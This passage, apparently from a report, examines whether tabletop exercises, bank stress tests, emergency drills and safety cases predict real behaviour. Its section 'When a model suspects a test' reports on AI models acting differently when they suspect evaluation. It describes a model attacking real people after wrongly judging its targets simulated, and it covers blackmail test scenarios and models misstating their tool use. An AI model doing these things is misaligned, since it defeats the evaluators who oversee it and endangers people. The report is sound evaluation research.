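Graydon and Holloway were deliberately looking for cases that would break these methods, so nine out of twelve is not the rate at which the methods go wrong in practice. They accept that a method with odd results in extreme cases might still be accurate on average, but point out that showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies, not more worked examples. The proposers had little of either. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, partly to set the method's own parameters. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation,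 and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but their agreement is weak evidence that it does.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples. Assessors must first be satisfied that the argument is logically sound and look for reasons it might be wrong, so they would reject a case with an obviously bad piece of evidence before calculating anything. The method also multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list of hazards, so a worthless list reduces the result to almost zero. This seems a real improvement, but Bloomfield and Rushby answer known counterexamples with more worked examples, and the method's inputs are still people's judgements.

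*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, applies the same general approach to advanced AI. It notes that Bloomfield and Rushby, writing about an earlier version of the approach, gave little weight to the absolute values and recommended using them only for comparisons. An AI developer could use such numbers to find the weaker of two arguments. A board that wants to know whether 80 per cent confidence is enough to release a model would need a record of how systems with that score had performed in deployment.

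## Experiments comparing hypothetical and real behaviour

People who rely on tabletop exercises assume that participants would do in a real event roughly what they say they would do. Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have tested similar assumptions by offering the same choice hypothetically and for real. AI developers have begun to test their models in a comparable way.

### One mouse or five

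In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn et al. (2018) brought students one at a time into a laboratory with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock, as the students learned straight afterwards. In all, 192 students made this choice, and another 83 from the same pool read a description of it and said what they would do.

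In the written scenario, 34 per cent of students said they would leave the shock to the five mice, compared with 16 per cent who did so in the laboratory. The written version therefore roughly doubled the apparent refusal rate, although most students chose to press the button in both versions.

All the students had also rated ten other hypothetical dilemmas, in which someone can save a group by sacrificing one person. Each extra point in favour of the sacrifice, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that a student would say they would redirect the shock (an odds ratio of 2.14). For the real decision in the laboratory, the odds ratio was only 1.35, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable it made them. If managers are similar, a tabletop exercise might help predict which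 of them would feel bad about shutting down a chatbot, but not which of them would do it.

The laboratory choice only appeared real, and on average students put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent. Only 12 were certain that no shock would come, and excluding them didn't change the results. No student made both the hypothetical and the laboratory choice, so the gap is a difference between two groups of students.

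Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in a commentary, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, that the study by Bostyn et al. was not the first of its kind. Bostyn et al. themselves cite a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

Bostyn et al. can only speculate about why the hypothetical answers differed from real behaviour. Their students had no experience of such dilemmas and may have misjudged how they would react, or they may have given the answer that made them look good. Both explanations could apply to a tabletop exercise, because few duty managers have ever suspended a chatbot and they give their answers in front of colleagues.

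### When answers on paper come close

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the offer is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled studies that had used the same method to measure both. People usually overstated what they would pay. The typical overstatement was modest, but some studies found a very large one, so no standard correction can be applied to hypothetical answers. Suspending a real chatbot also takes resources, since someone has to answer the extra calls.

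Doctors' answers to written cases have come closer to how they treat patients. Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, sent actors posing as patients to doctors who had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. Doctors also worked through written versions of the cases, and the researchers scored both against the same criteria for good care. The average score on the written cases was slightly below the average with the actors, and closer to it than the score from medical records. Written cases are therefore a reasonable way to measure a group of doctors, but they may not show which individual doctors will miss something, because errors in both directions can cancel out in an average.

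Another fairly successful comparison comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to vote on individual citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, asked survey respondents from the same population to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics, such as country of origin. They compared how much each characteristic changed support in the survey and in the real votes. The results were close, especially when respondents saw two applicants side by side. Other ways of presenting the same information did less well, so format alone can affect a scenario's accuracy.

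Several features could explain why hypothetical answers predicted real behaviour better in these two comparisons than in the mouse experiment. Peabody's doctors were responding to written cases about work they did every day. They also had to say in their own words what they would ask and which tests they would order, which is harder than recognising the right answer in a list. The Swiss respondents had much the same facts as the voters, who had also decided largely from a written description. Voters also give up almost nothing by voting, so making a vote hypothetical removes less of the incentive than making a payment hypothetical.

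This comparison draws on unrelated studies, and none of them varied these features one at a time, except for the formats in the Swiss survey. It is still a rough guide to which parts of a tabletop exercise are fair tests. If the retailer's legal team has to decide from a two-page memo whether to notify the regulator, an exercise built around a two-page memo is probably a fair test. A meeting-room exercise is much less like the situation of a call-centre worker deciding whether to log a complaint while eleven callers wait.

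### When a model suspects a test

People in a tabletop exercise always know that it is one. AI models also often recognise that they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Much of the evidence for releasing a model comes from tests in which a developer invents a situation and records what the model does. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results can overstate how well it will behave with customers.

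A made-up example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from them. Suppose an unsafe model would misbehave in 30 per cent of the situations a developer tests if it treated them all as real. It would then have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing twenty independent tests. If it instead recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 3 per cent of tests and has a 54 per cent chance of passing all twenty. A safe model would also pass them all, so the developer learns very little from a clean record about which kind of model it has.

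The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

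Anthropic also looked in the model's internal workings for signs that it acted on the possibility of a test, rather than only considering it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

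These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Readers can't correct the test results without knowing the direction and size of that change. A 43 per cent rate would matter little if the model only became more polite, but a great deal if it stopped doing something dangerous.

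Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, seemed largely able to tell tests from real use, but that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI has said that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

Anthropic decided that one set of results was not worth publishing in full because it did not trust the tests "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests placed models in three kinds of extreme scenario, designed to tempt them into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that the situations looked like tests. The suite consisted of many similar variants of the three scenarios, and Anthropic expected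 a model that recognised some of them to recognise the rest, so adding more variants would not have helped.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put the model through simulated versions of the same task. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

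This resembles the mouse experiment, with the same decision-maker both describing a choice and making it. It suggests that asking a model what it would do in a scenario is a poor substitute for putting the model in one. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model had concluded that nothing was real. A model could mistakenly reach the same conclusion in deployment.

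### Forecasts from replayed conversations

An alternative to inventing scenarios is to test models on what real users have already typed. Researchers at OpenAI described such "production evaluations" in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed with a larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grader model counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, so that each forecast could be compared with the actual rate.

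The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 per cent of real conversations that it mislabelled as tests. By contrast, it identified 99 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

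The forecasts usually predicted correctly whether a problem would grow or shrink. When the real rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got 7 right. With smaller changes included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team made its forecasts without having seen the outcomes. The forecasts for the other nine were reconstructions.

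Forecasts of the actual rates were less even. These are some of the better and worse ones for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
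| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The second row covers "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This row is impressive because the rate more than tripled, which nobody could have guessed from the previous model. Anyone who compared the forecast with the previous model's rate would have expected a large fall.

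A forecaster could also have assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. Williams and colleagues compared their method with this assumption, and over all 20 categories the method did no better. It was closer in 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine stable ones. Doing better where rates change is useful in a safety test because developers already know about the stable problems, but before release nobody knows which categories will be stable.

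"Before release" in the title also needs some qualification. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but they did not reliably beat either alternative. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the figures for the alternatives, and both corrections made its own method compare less favourably. In the final comparison, the replays still did slightly better than the difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues say that readers should not treat this as confirmation.

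Their analysis of what went wrong is probably the most useful part for anyone designing a desk test. The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own real use, so the users' messages were right and only the technical environment differed. For example, tools didn't respond as they do in the live product. Most of the largest errors remained. In a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

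The environment is harder still to copy for models that work as agents, calling tools hundreds of times in one task. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a second model simulated the tools' responses, and a third tried to pick the real session out of each pair. The third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 12 per cent of the time when the simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, among other things. Realistic simulation is therefore possible, but it depends on records that a company has only after people have used its product.

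Outside researchers mostly lack such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss using public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An auditor could use them as a rough check, but hardly as grounds for approving a release.

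Even a company with all the data faces two limits. The same grader produced the forecast and the outcome, so if it missed half of all lies in both, the forecast would still look perfect. Replays also usually miss rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Finding those failures still requires staged tests, even though models may recognise that they are being tested.

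### From one decision to an organisation

For individuals, the gap between hypothetical and real behaviour varies from almost nothing to a factor of 21, in either direction. The students were more willing to act in real situations than in hypothetical ones, whereas people in payment studies mostly promised more than they paid. Readers of a tabletop exercise report therefore can't assume that the participants were simply too optimistic about themselves.

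A governance framework depends on several people acting in turn, which none of these experiments measured. The retailer's suspension rule takes four steps, from recognising a complaint to suspending the chatbot. Suppose the person at each step does what they said they would do in the exercise 90 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the procedure works only 66 per cent of the time, even though each individual forecast was fairly accurate. The result also depends on how the steps connect. If two managers receive the alert and either can act on it, the figure rises to 72 per cent.

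The experiments also made it clear to each person that the decision was theirs. Every student knew that they had to decide whether to press the button, and each Swiss voter had a ballot paper. In a company, people may spend the first hour of an incident finding out who is responsible for the decision, or may each assume that someone else has made it. The replays do not include the company. They can forecast that a model will lie about its tools 200 times in 100,000 replies, but not whether anyone at the company will read that forecast or delay a release because of it. Testing that requires studying an organisation that rehearsed its response and then had to carry it out.

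## Emergency exercises and bank stress tests that were followed by the real event

Emergency services and banks routinely test their plans, and some have then faced an event much like the one they had tested for. Health staff in Greater Manchester rehearsed for a mass-casualty attack two months before one happened.

### Two exercises and a bombing

Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise held on 22 March 2017 for 108 people, mostly commanders from the region's health organisations. The scenario involved about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns, from two simultaneous incidents. Participants worked with a draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital should expect.

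Exercise Socrates, held a week later, was operations-based. In its scenario, terrorists bombed Manchester airport and shot people there. Ambulance staff used the same draft plan to distribute 187 simulated casualties. Hospital staff received the casualties' details in real time and practised sorting patients and planning their care.

On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a concert was ending. He killed 22 people, and 111 others needed hospital treatment, according to the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders. The ambulance service decided that night to use the draft plan. Saunders accepted that it worked well, because casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries and staff were waiting for them, but he was concerned about how long patients took to get there. One concertgoer with serious injuries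 waited two hours on the floor of the railway station next door.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, asked health staff what the two exercises had contributed. One interviewee said nobody would have chosen to follow the draft plan without the confidence from the Socrates exercise. Another said ambulance controllers didn't have to phone hospitals to ask whether they could take ten patients. A clinician who had learned in the exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries said, "I behaved differently that night". Staff had also fixed a problem with blood supplies that the exercise had exposed.

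These accounts are fairly good evidence that the exercises changed what people did, since each describes a specific change and what prompted it. It is harder to know how many patients benefited. Several interviewees believed that the changes saved lives, but they could not know what would have happened that night without the changes.

### How strong the evidence is

Skryabina and colleagues write that their study provides "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. But their evidence is 86 survey responses, 79 of them from people who responded to the Manchester bombing, and interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders.

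Health organisations passed on a link to the survey between August and December 2017, and staff chose whether to answer. Nobody knows how many saw the link and ignored it. Of the 108 people who attended the Elsa exercise, 13 replied, though some of the others may not have worked on the night of the attack. People who found an exercise useful may have been more likely to answer.

Thirty-six of the respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Skryabina and colleagues compared the two groups on 18 measures, including how clear people were about their roles, how well their organisation communicated and how effective their own response was. The groups differed only in how well they said their training had prepared them, with an average score of 3.61 among people who had taken part in an exercise and 3.06 among the others.

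That difference is probably not due to chance. Its p-value was 0.001, and if the exercises had no effect on anything, a result that extreme would appear in at least one of 18 independent comparisons only about 2 per cent of the time. But it is a difference in how prepared people felt. The two groups' average ratings of the effectiveness of their own response were 4.06 and 3.94, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In both groups, 79 per cent said they had followed their organisation's major incident plan.

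The survey doesn't show that the exercises failed, either. Its groups were so small that it could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more on most ratings. Staff who had taken part in an exercise also worked alongside staff who hadn't, and one consultant recalled colleagues saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If the exercises helped everyone on a shift, comparing people within that shift would understate the benefit.

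However, the word "objective" isn't justified, because the study has no treatment times, no independent observers and no comparison with a city that hadn't held an exercise. Three of the five authors worked for the public health department that ran emergency exercises, although they had not delivered these two. The interviews support the more modest claim that a recent exercise helped some staff act faster and with more confidence.

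Only five of the 13 survey respondents who attended Elsa, a tabletop exercise, said that it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 24 of the 28 who attended Socrates, an operations-based exercise. The results are hard to compare because eight people attended both exercises and count in both groups. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, while most of the survey's respondents had hands-on roles, which Socrates gave people a chance to practise. Skryabina and colleagues say that they had too few participants to analyse the two types of exercise separately.

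The timing was also unusually favourable. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a major live exercise every three years, and the bombing came 54 days after Socrates. An attack at a random time would have about a 5 per cent chance of coming that soon after a three-yearly exercise. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing the role's actions and then "worked like clockwork", but doubted that it would have gone the same way six months after the exercise.

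### A fault the police had already found

The response at the arena went much worse. Only three paramedics went into the City Room, and for the first 44 minutes there was only one. Nobody took stretchers in from the ambulances, so police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried injured people out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters, who have suitable stretchers and training, weren't there. Saunders concluded that John Atkinson, who died, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better. He found a remote possibility that another victim, Saffie-Rose Roussos, could have survived.

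Part of the trouble began with the Force Duty Officer, the police inspector who takes initial command of a major incident. Dale Sexton, the inspector on duty, declared Operation Plato, the police plan for an armed terrorist on the move, after mistaken reports of gunshots. He didn't tell the other emergency services, as the plan required, so they had to judge the danger to their crews without knowing the police's assessment of it. By 22:57, 26 minutes after the explosion, people were struggling to reach him by phone.

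In May 2016, Greater Manchester Police took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, which staged a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. The Force Duty Officer was overwhelmed in that exercise too, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), and Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to prepare. In November 2016, six months before the bombing, the police inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable in person that a Force Duty Officer could be overwhelmed in an attack by gunmen, The Independent reported.

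In July 2016, the force had rehearsed an attack in the City Room itself, during Exercise Sherman, so it cannot blame an unrealistic setting. The Independent quotes the inquiry's counsel as saying that the issues raised by these exercises all arose again, to some extent, on the night of the bombing.

Sexton disputes part of this account. He told the inquiry that he was not overwhelmed and that he deliberately withheld the declaration from the other services because he feared they would refuse to send people into the City Room. If he was right, a second officer to share the workload might have made no difference. Saunders rejected this explanation and found that Sexton had too much to do. In a 2022 statement, the Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police accepted the inquiry's findings and said the force had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on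 the Force Duty Officer.

Winchester Accord worked as a test because it exposed a serious fault a year in advance, but the force failed to fix it. The hospitals had only two months, but they made what one interviewee described as basic, easy fixes. The police's problem may have been harder to fix, since relieving an overloaded officer can require more staff and a different command structure. The force has since added control-room staff and brought them together on one site.

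The wider failures were mostly in how responders learned and applied the plans. Saunders found that many responders didn't know the plans, that some plans were unclear even to those who did, and that staff who understood them didn't always follow them. Greater Manchester Police had three different plans for Operation Plato, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one applied. An exercise for selected staff can miss this problem, because the people on duty during the real event may never have seen the plan. Saunders recommended that the ambulance service include non-specialist crews in joint exercises.

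Police, fire and ambulance services also had shared principles for working together, known as JESIP, which call for commanders to meet at one place, share information and assess the risks jointly. The commanders did not meet at one place that night or communicate effectively, and Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* puts this first in the inquiry's list of 12 key failures. *A social identity perspective on interoperability in the emergency services* cites a review of 32 major incidents between 1986 and 2010 that found persistent problems with coordination, and the services adopted JESIP in response.

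JESIP had failed in earlier incidents as well, and at one point during the hearings Saunders suggested abandoning it. He kept it because the witnesses, who were experienced practitioners, all told him that its principles were the best way to get help to injured people. They may well be right, but they endorsed it despite its repeated failures in operation.

### A plan for a different pandemic

The British government also rehearsed for a pandemic before Covid-19, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published in July 2024, concluded that this belief was "dangerously mistaken", and the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

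The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. In the worst case, as The Herald describes it, half the population would fall ill and 2.5 per cent of those people would die, about 840,000 in all. Planners did not expect to contain such an outbreak, so they concentrated on coping with its effects. They also considered new diseases other than flu, but assumed these would behave like SARS, which is much easier to contain, and would kill no more than about 200 people in the UK, which left a large gap between the two scenarios. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, as SARS was, but it spread as a pandemic.

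Hallett found that the government had never properly tested the 2011 strategy and that, when Covid-19 arrived, it neither applied the strategy nor adapted it. The failure came at uptake, because ministers judged that the plan didn't suit the event and abandoned it, so the pandemic provides little evidence of how well the written strategy would have worked. Usability may also have been a problem. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* describes policy documents that were out of date, full of jargon and so complicated that they could cause long delays.

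The best-known rehearsal was Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic in October 2016. It involved 950 representatives, including staff from the health department and the NHS. Its official conclusion was that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, although people sometimes cite it as an example of false reassurance. According to Peters in *Lloyd*, a news report on evidence to the inquiry, central government kept the lessons secret from local government.

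The exercise led to 22 recommendations. In Scotland, eight were still incomplete when Covid-19 struck more than three years later. That count understates the problem, because the eight included expanding social care capacity and checking that protective masks fitted the staff who would wear them, both of which would matter in almost any airborne pandemic.

Finishing all 22 would still have left a serious gap, because Cygnus participants did not practise stopping or slowing transmission. According to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024), no British exercise before Covid-19 had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. In 2020, officials had to build a mass testing and tracing system from almost nothing.

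Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise in February 2016, came closer to the real event because it was about MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. It produced 12 recommended actions, but no one was made responsible for them and the health department carried them out only in part, so the better choice of scenario didn't help much.

For about ten years, national risk assessments referred to contingency plans for an outbreak like SARS. The inquiry repeatedly asked the government for these plans, received none, and was not satisfied that they had ever existed. Asking to see the plans would have been a better test than reading the risk assessment, which listed the risk with a control beside it.

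### Three bank failures

In a bank stress test, a supervisor or the bank itself imagines a recession or some other shock, uses the bank's real accounts to calculate the losses, and checks whether the bank would have enough capital left. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other lenders. Unlike most tabletop exercises, these tests have a numerical pass mark, which makes their results easier to compare with what happened next.

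| Institution | Scenario | Result | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Ten years of heavy mortgage losses, with house prices based on a regional slump in the 1980s | Both still passing in mid-2008 | The US government took control of both in September 2008 |
| Dexia | A European recession, without a government default or a loss of access to funding | Passed in July 2011, with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent against a minimum of 5 | Governments rescued and broke up the bank in October 2011 |
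| Silicon Valley Bank | The bank's own scenarios for a sudden loss of cash; the supervisor's first stress test was not due until 2024 | Failed its own tests | Collapsed on 10 March 2023 |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy and guarantee home loans. From 2002, their regulator used a stress test to set how much capital they needed. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two separate faults. The test assumed too small a fall in house prices. The regulator also never updated the model that turned falling prices into losses while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing.

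Either fault alone would have made the test underestimate losses substantially. Even if the regulator had tested the crash in house prices that actually occurred, it would have calculated too small a loss, because the model reflected how an earlier generation of borrowers had behaved. The rescue eventually cost the US Treasury about $187 billion, though the two companies later paid large sums back in dividends.

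Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed a 2011 stress test of 90 European banks. Eight failed, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*. Dexia's score was more than twice the minimum, but the test mainly measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses in a recession. Dexia was vulnerable because it relied heavily on short-term borrowing while holding long-term assets, including the bonds of indebted European governments. When lenders lost confidence that autumn, it couldn't replace the money they withdrew. Belgium bought the bank's Belgian arm for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

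The capital figure may have been accurate, since a bank with enough capital can still run out of cash. The authority's scenario allowed for higher borrowing costs, but not for lenders to stop lending.

Silicon Valley Bank had not yet taken a supervisory stress test when it failed in 2023, though people often describe it as having passed. *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the bank had grown so quickly that the transition rules delayed its first test until 2024. A test might not have caught the problem anyway, because the Federal Reserve's main 2022 scenario was a deep recession with very low interest rates, and the bank was vulnerable to rising rates, which cut the value of its bonds.

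Silicon Valley Bank failed internal tests of whether it might run short of cash, and responded in part by changing the tests' assumptions. When a model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank too much, managers also changed that model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This reduced the measured risk without changing the bank's position. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next morning.

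Supervisors also knew about many of the weaknesses. They had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. The review criticises the Federal Reserve for moving too slowly to make the bank fix the weaknesses. These admissions are fairly credible because the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct and had reasons to be lenient.

### When stress tests helped

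The clearest success came in 2009, during the financial crisis. American supervisors tested the 19 largest banking groups against a scenario in which unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010. The Federal Reserve reported in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that ten of the groups needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten met their requirement by November without further government money.

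Unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent in 2010, so the real economy was fairly close to the test's scenario, and the tested groups got through it. The test was only one of several reasons, since the Treasury had also promised capital to any group that couldn't raise it and the Federal Reserve was lending heavily. But each group that failed the test had a specific sum to raise and six months to raise it, whereas Exercise Alice produced 12 actions that were not assigned to anyone.

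In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared banks that took part in Europe's 2016 stress test with banks that didn't. Afterwards, the participants reduced the riskiness of their lending relative to the others. The reduction was larger at banks that supervisors had questioned more intensively during the test, which suggests that the questioning itself helped.

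Supervisors didn't choose the participants at random, and larger banks may have had other reasons to become more cautious. Less risky lending also doesn't show that a bank would survive a crisis. Even so, this is better evidence of an effect than Manchester's survey, because it relies on banks' loan records rather than staff's memories of their preparation.

### Which failures count against the test

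A plan or institution can fail after testing because the test used the wrong scenario or outdated assumptions, or because people found a fault and didn't fix it. A single case can involve more than one of these causes.

| Failure | Examples | Would repeating the same test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | Planning for flu without trying to stop transmission; Dexia's test without a loss of funding; the mild fall in house prices for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | No, however often anyone repeats it |
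| Stale assumptions | The unchanged mortgage model; the 2011 pandemic strategy | Only if someone first updates the data, model or plan |
| Fault found but not repaired | The overloaded Force Duty Officer; the unfinished work after Cygnus and Alice; Silicon Valley Bank's shortage of cash | Yes, but people already knew |

Only the first two give false reassurance. When a desk test reveals a fault and the organisation doesn't fix it, the test has still done its job. Winchester Accord, Cygnus and Silicon Valley Bank's internal tests therefore don't belong in a calculation of how often a pass can be trusted, since none of them was a pass. The calculation should include Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Dexia, which passed and then failed, and the Manchester hospital plan, which did well enough in Socrates for staff to trust it and then worked in the real event.

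People who did not take part in an exercise can mistake one that exposed faults that were never repaired for a success. A company may tell its board that it held a crisis exercise without mentioning that it went badly, which gives the board the same false reassurance as a poor scenario would. The board would learn more by asking which faults the exercise found and who has fixed them.

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so, like a list of AI incidents, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The Manchester hospital study has a different bias, since it was possible only when two exercises happened to come just before an attack.

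The 2011 European test comes closer to providing a denominator, because the authority published results for every bank. Eighty-two banks passed, including Dexia, which needed rescuing within three months, and the parent group of Bankia, a Spanish bank that needed rescuing the following year. Calculating a rate would mean following all 82 and deciding which of them had faced anything like the scenario and how to count those that survived with help, since the European Central Bank lent banks about €1 trillion in the winter after the test.

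## Safety cases in accident inquiries and field studies

A safety case passes when someone with authority finds its argument convincing, unlike a bank stress test, which has a numerical pass mark. Much of that argument is reasoned on paper, even when some of the evidence comes from real tests.

### One short argument

Suppose the electricity retailer writes a safety case for its chatbot. The main claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for answering household customers' questions about bills and discounts. Three sub-claims support this claim.

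| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found every way the chatbot could do serious harm | A list of 14 hazards from a two-day workshop | Customers ask only about bills and discounts |
| The chatbot seldom gives a wrong closing date | Three wrong answers to 2,000 test questions | Customers phrase their questions much as the testers did |
| If it gives a wrong date, staff suspend it before many customers act on the answer | A tabletop exercise in which the duty manager suspended it within two hours | Call-centre staff log complaints |

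Only the 2,000 questions involved running the chatbot. The workshop and the exercise were discussions. It is a judgement that the 14 listed hazards are the only ones, and that the three sub-claims are enough to support the main claim. The table does not cover, for example, a wrong answer to a customer who depends on a dialysis machine at home and asks whether the power will be off tomorrow.

The assumptions in the last column are the easiest part to write and often the easiest to check. For example, a morning in the call centre would show that staff log about one complaint in ten. A confidence score on each row wouldn't replace that visit, and Graydon and Holloway found that most methods for combining such scores can give implausible results.

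### What the Nimrod's reviewers signed

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a very hot air pipe in a compartment the crew couldn't reach. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the accident, was meant to identify, assess and reduce hazards that could destroy the aircraft. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists some of the mistakes in that safety case.

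| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews used it routinely throughout flights, for extra air conditioning |
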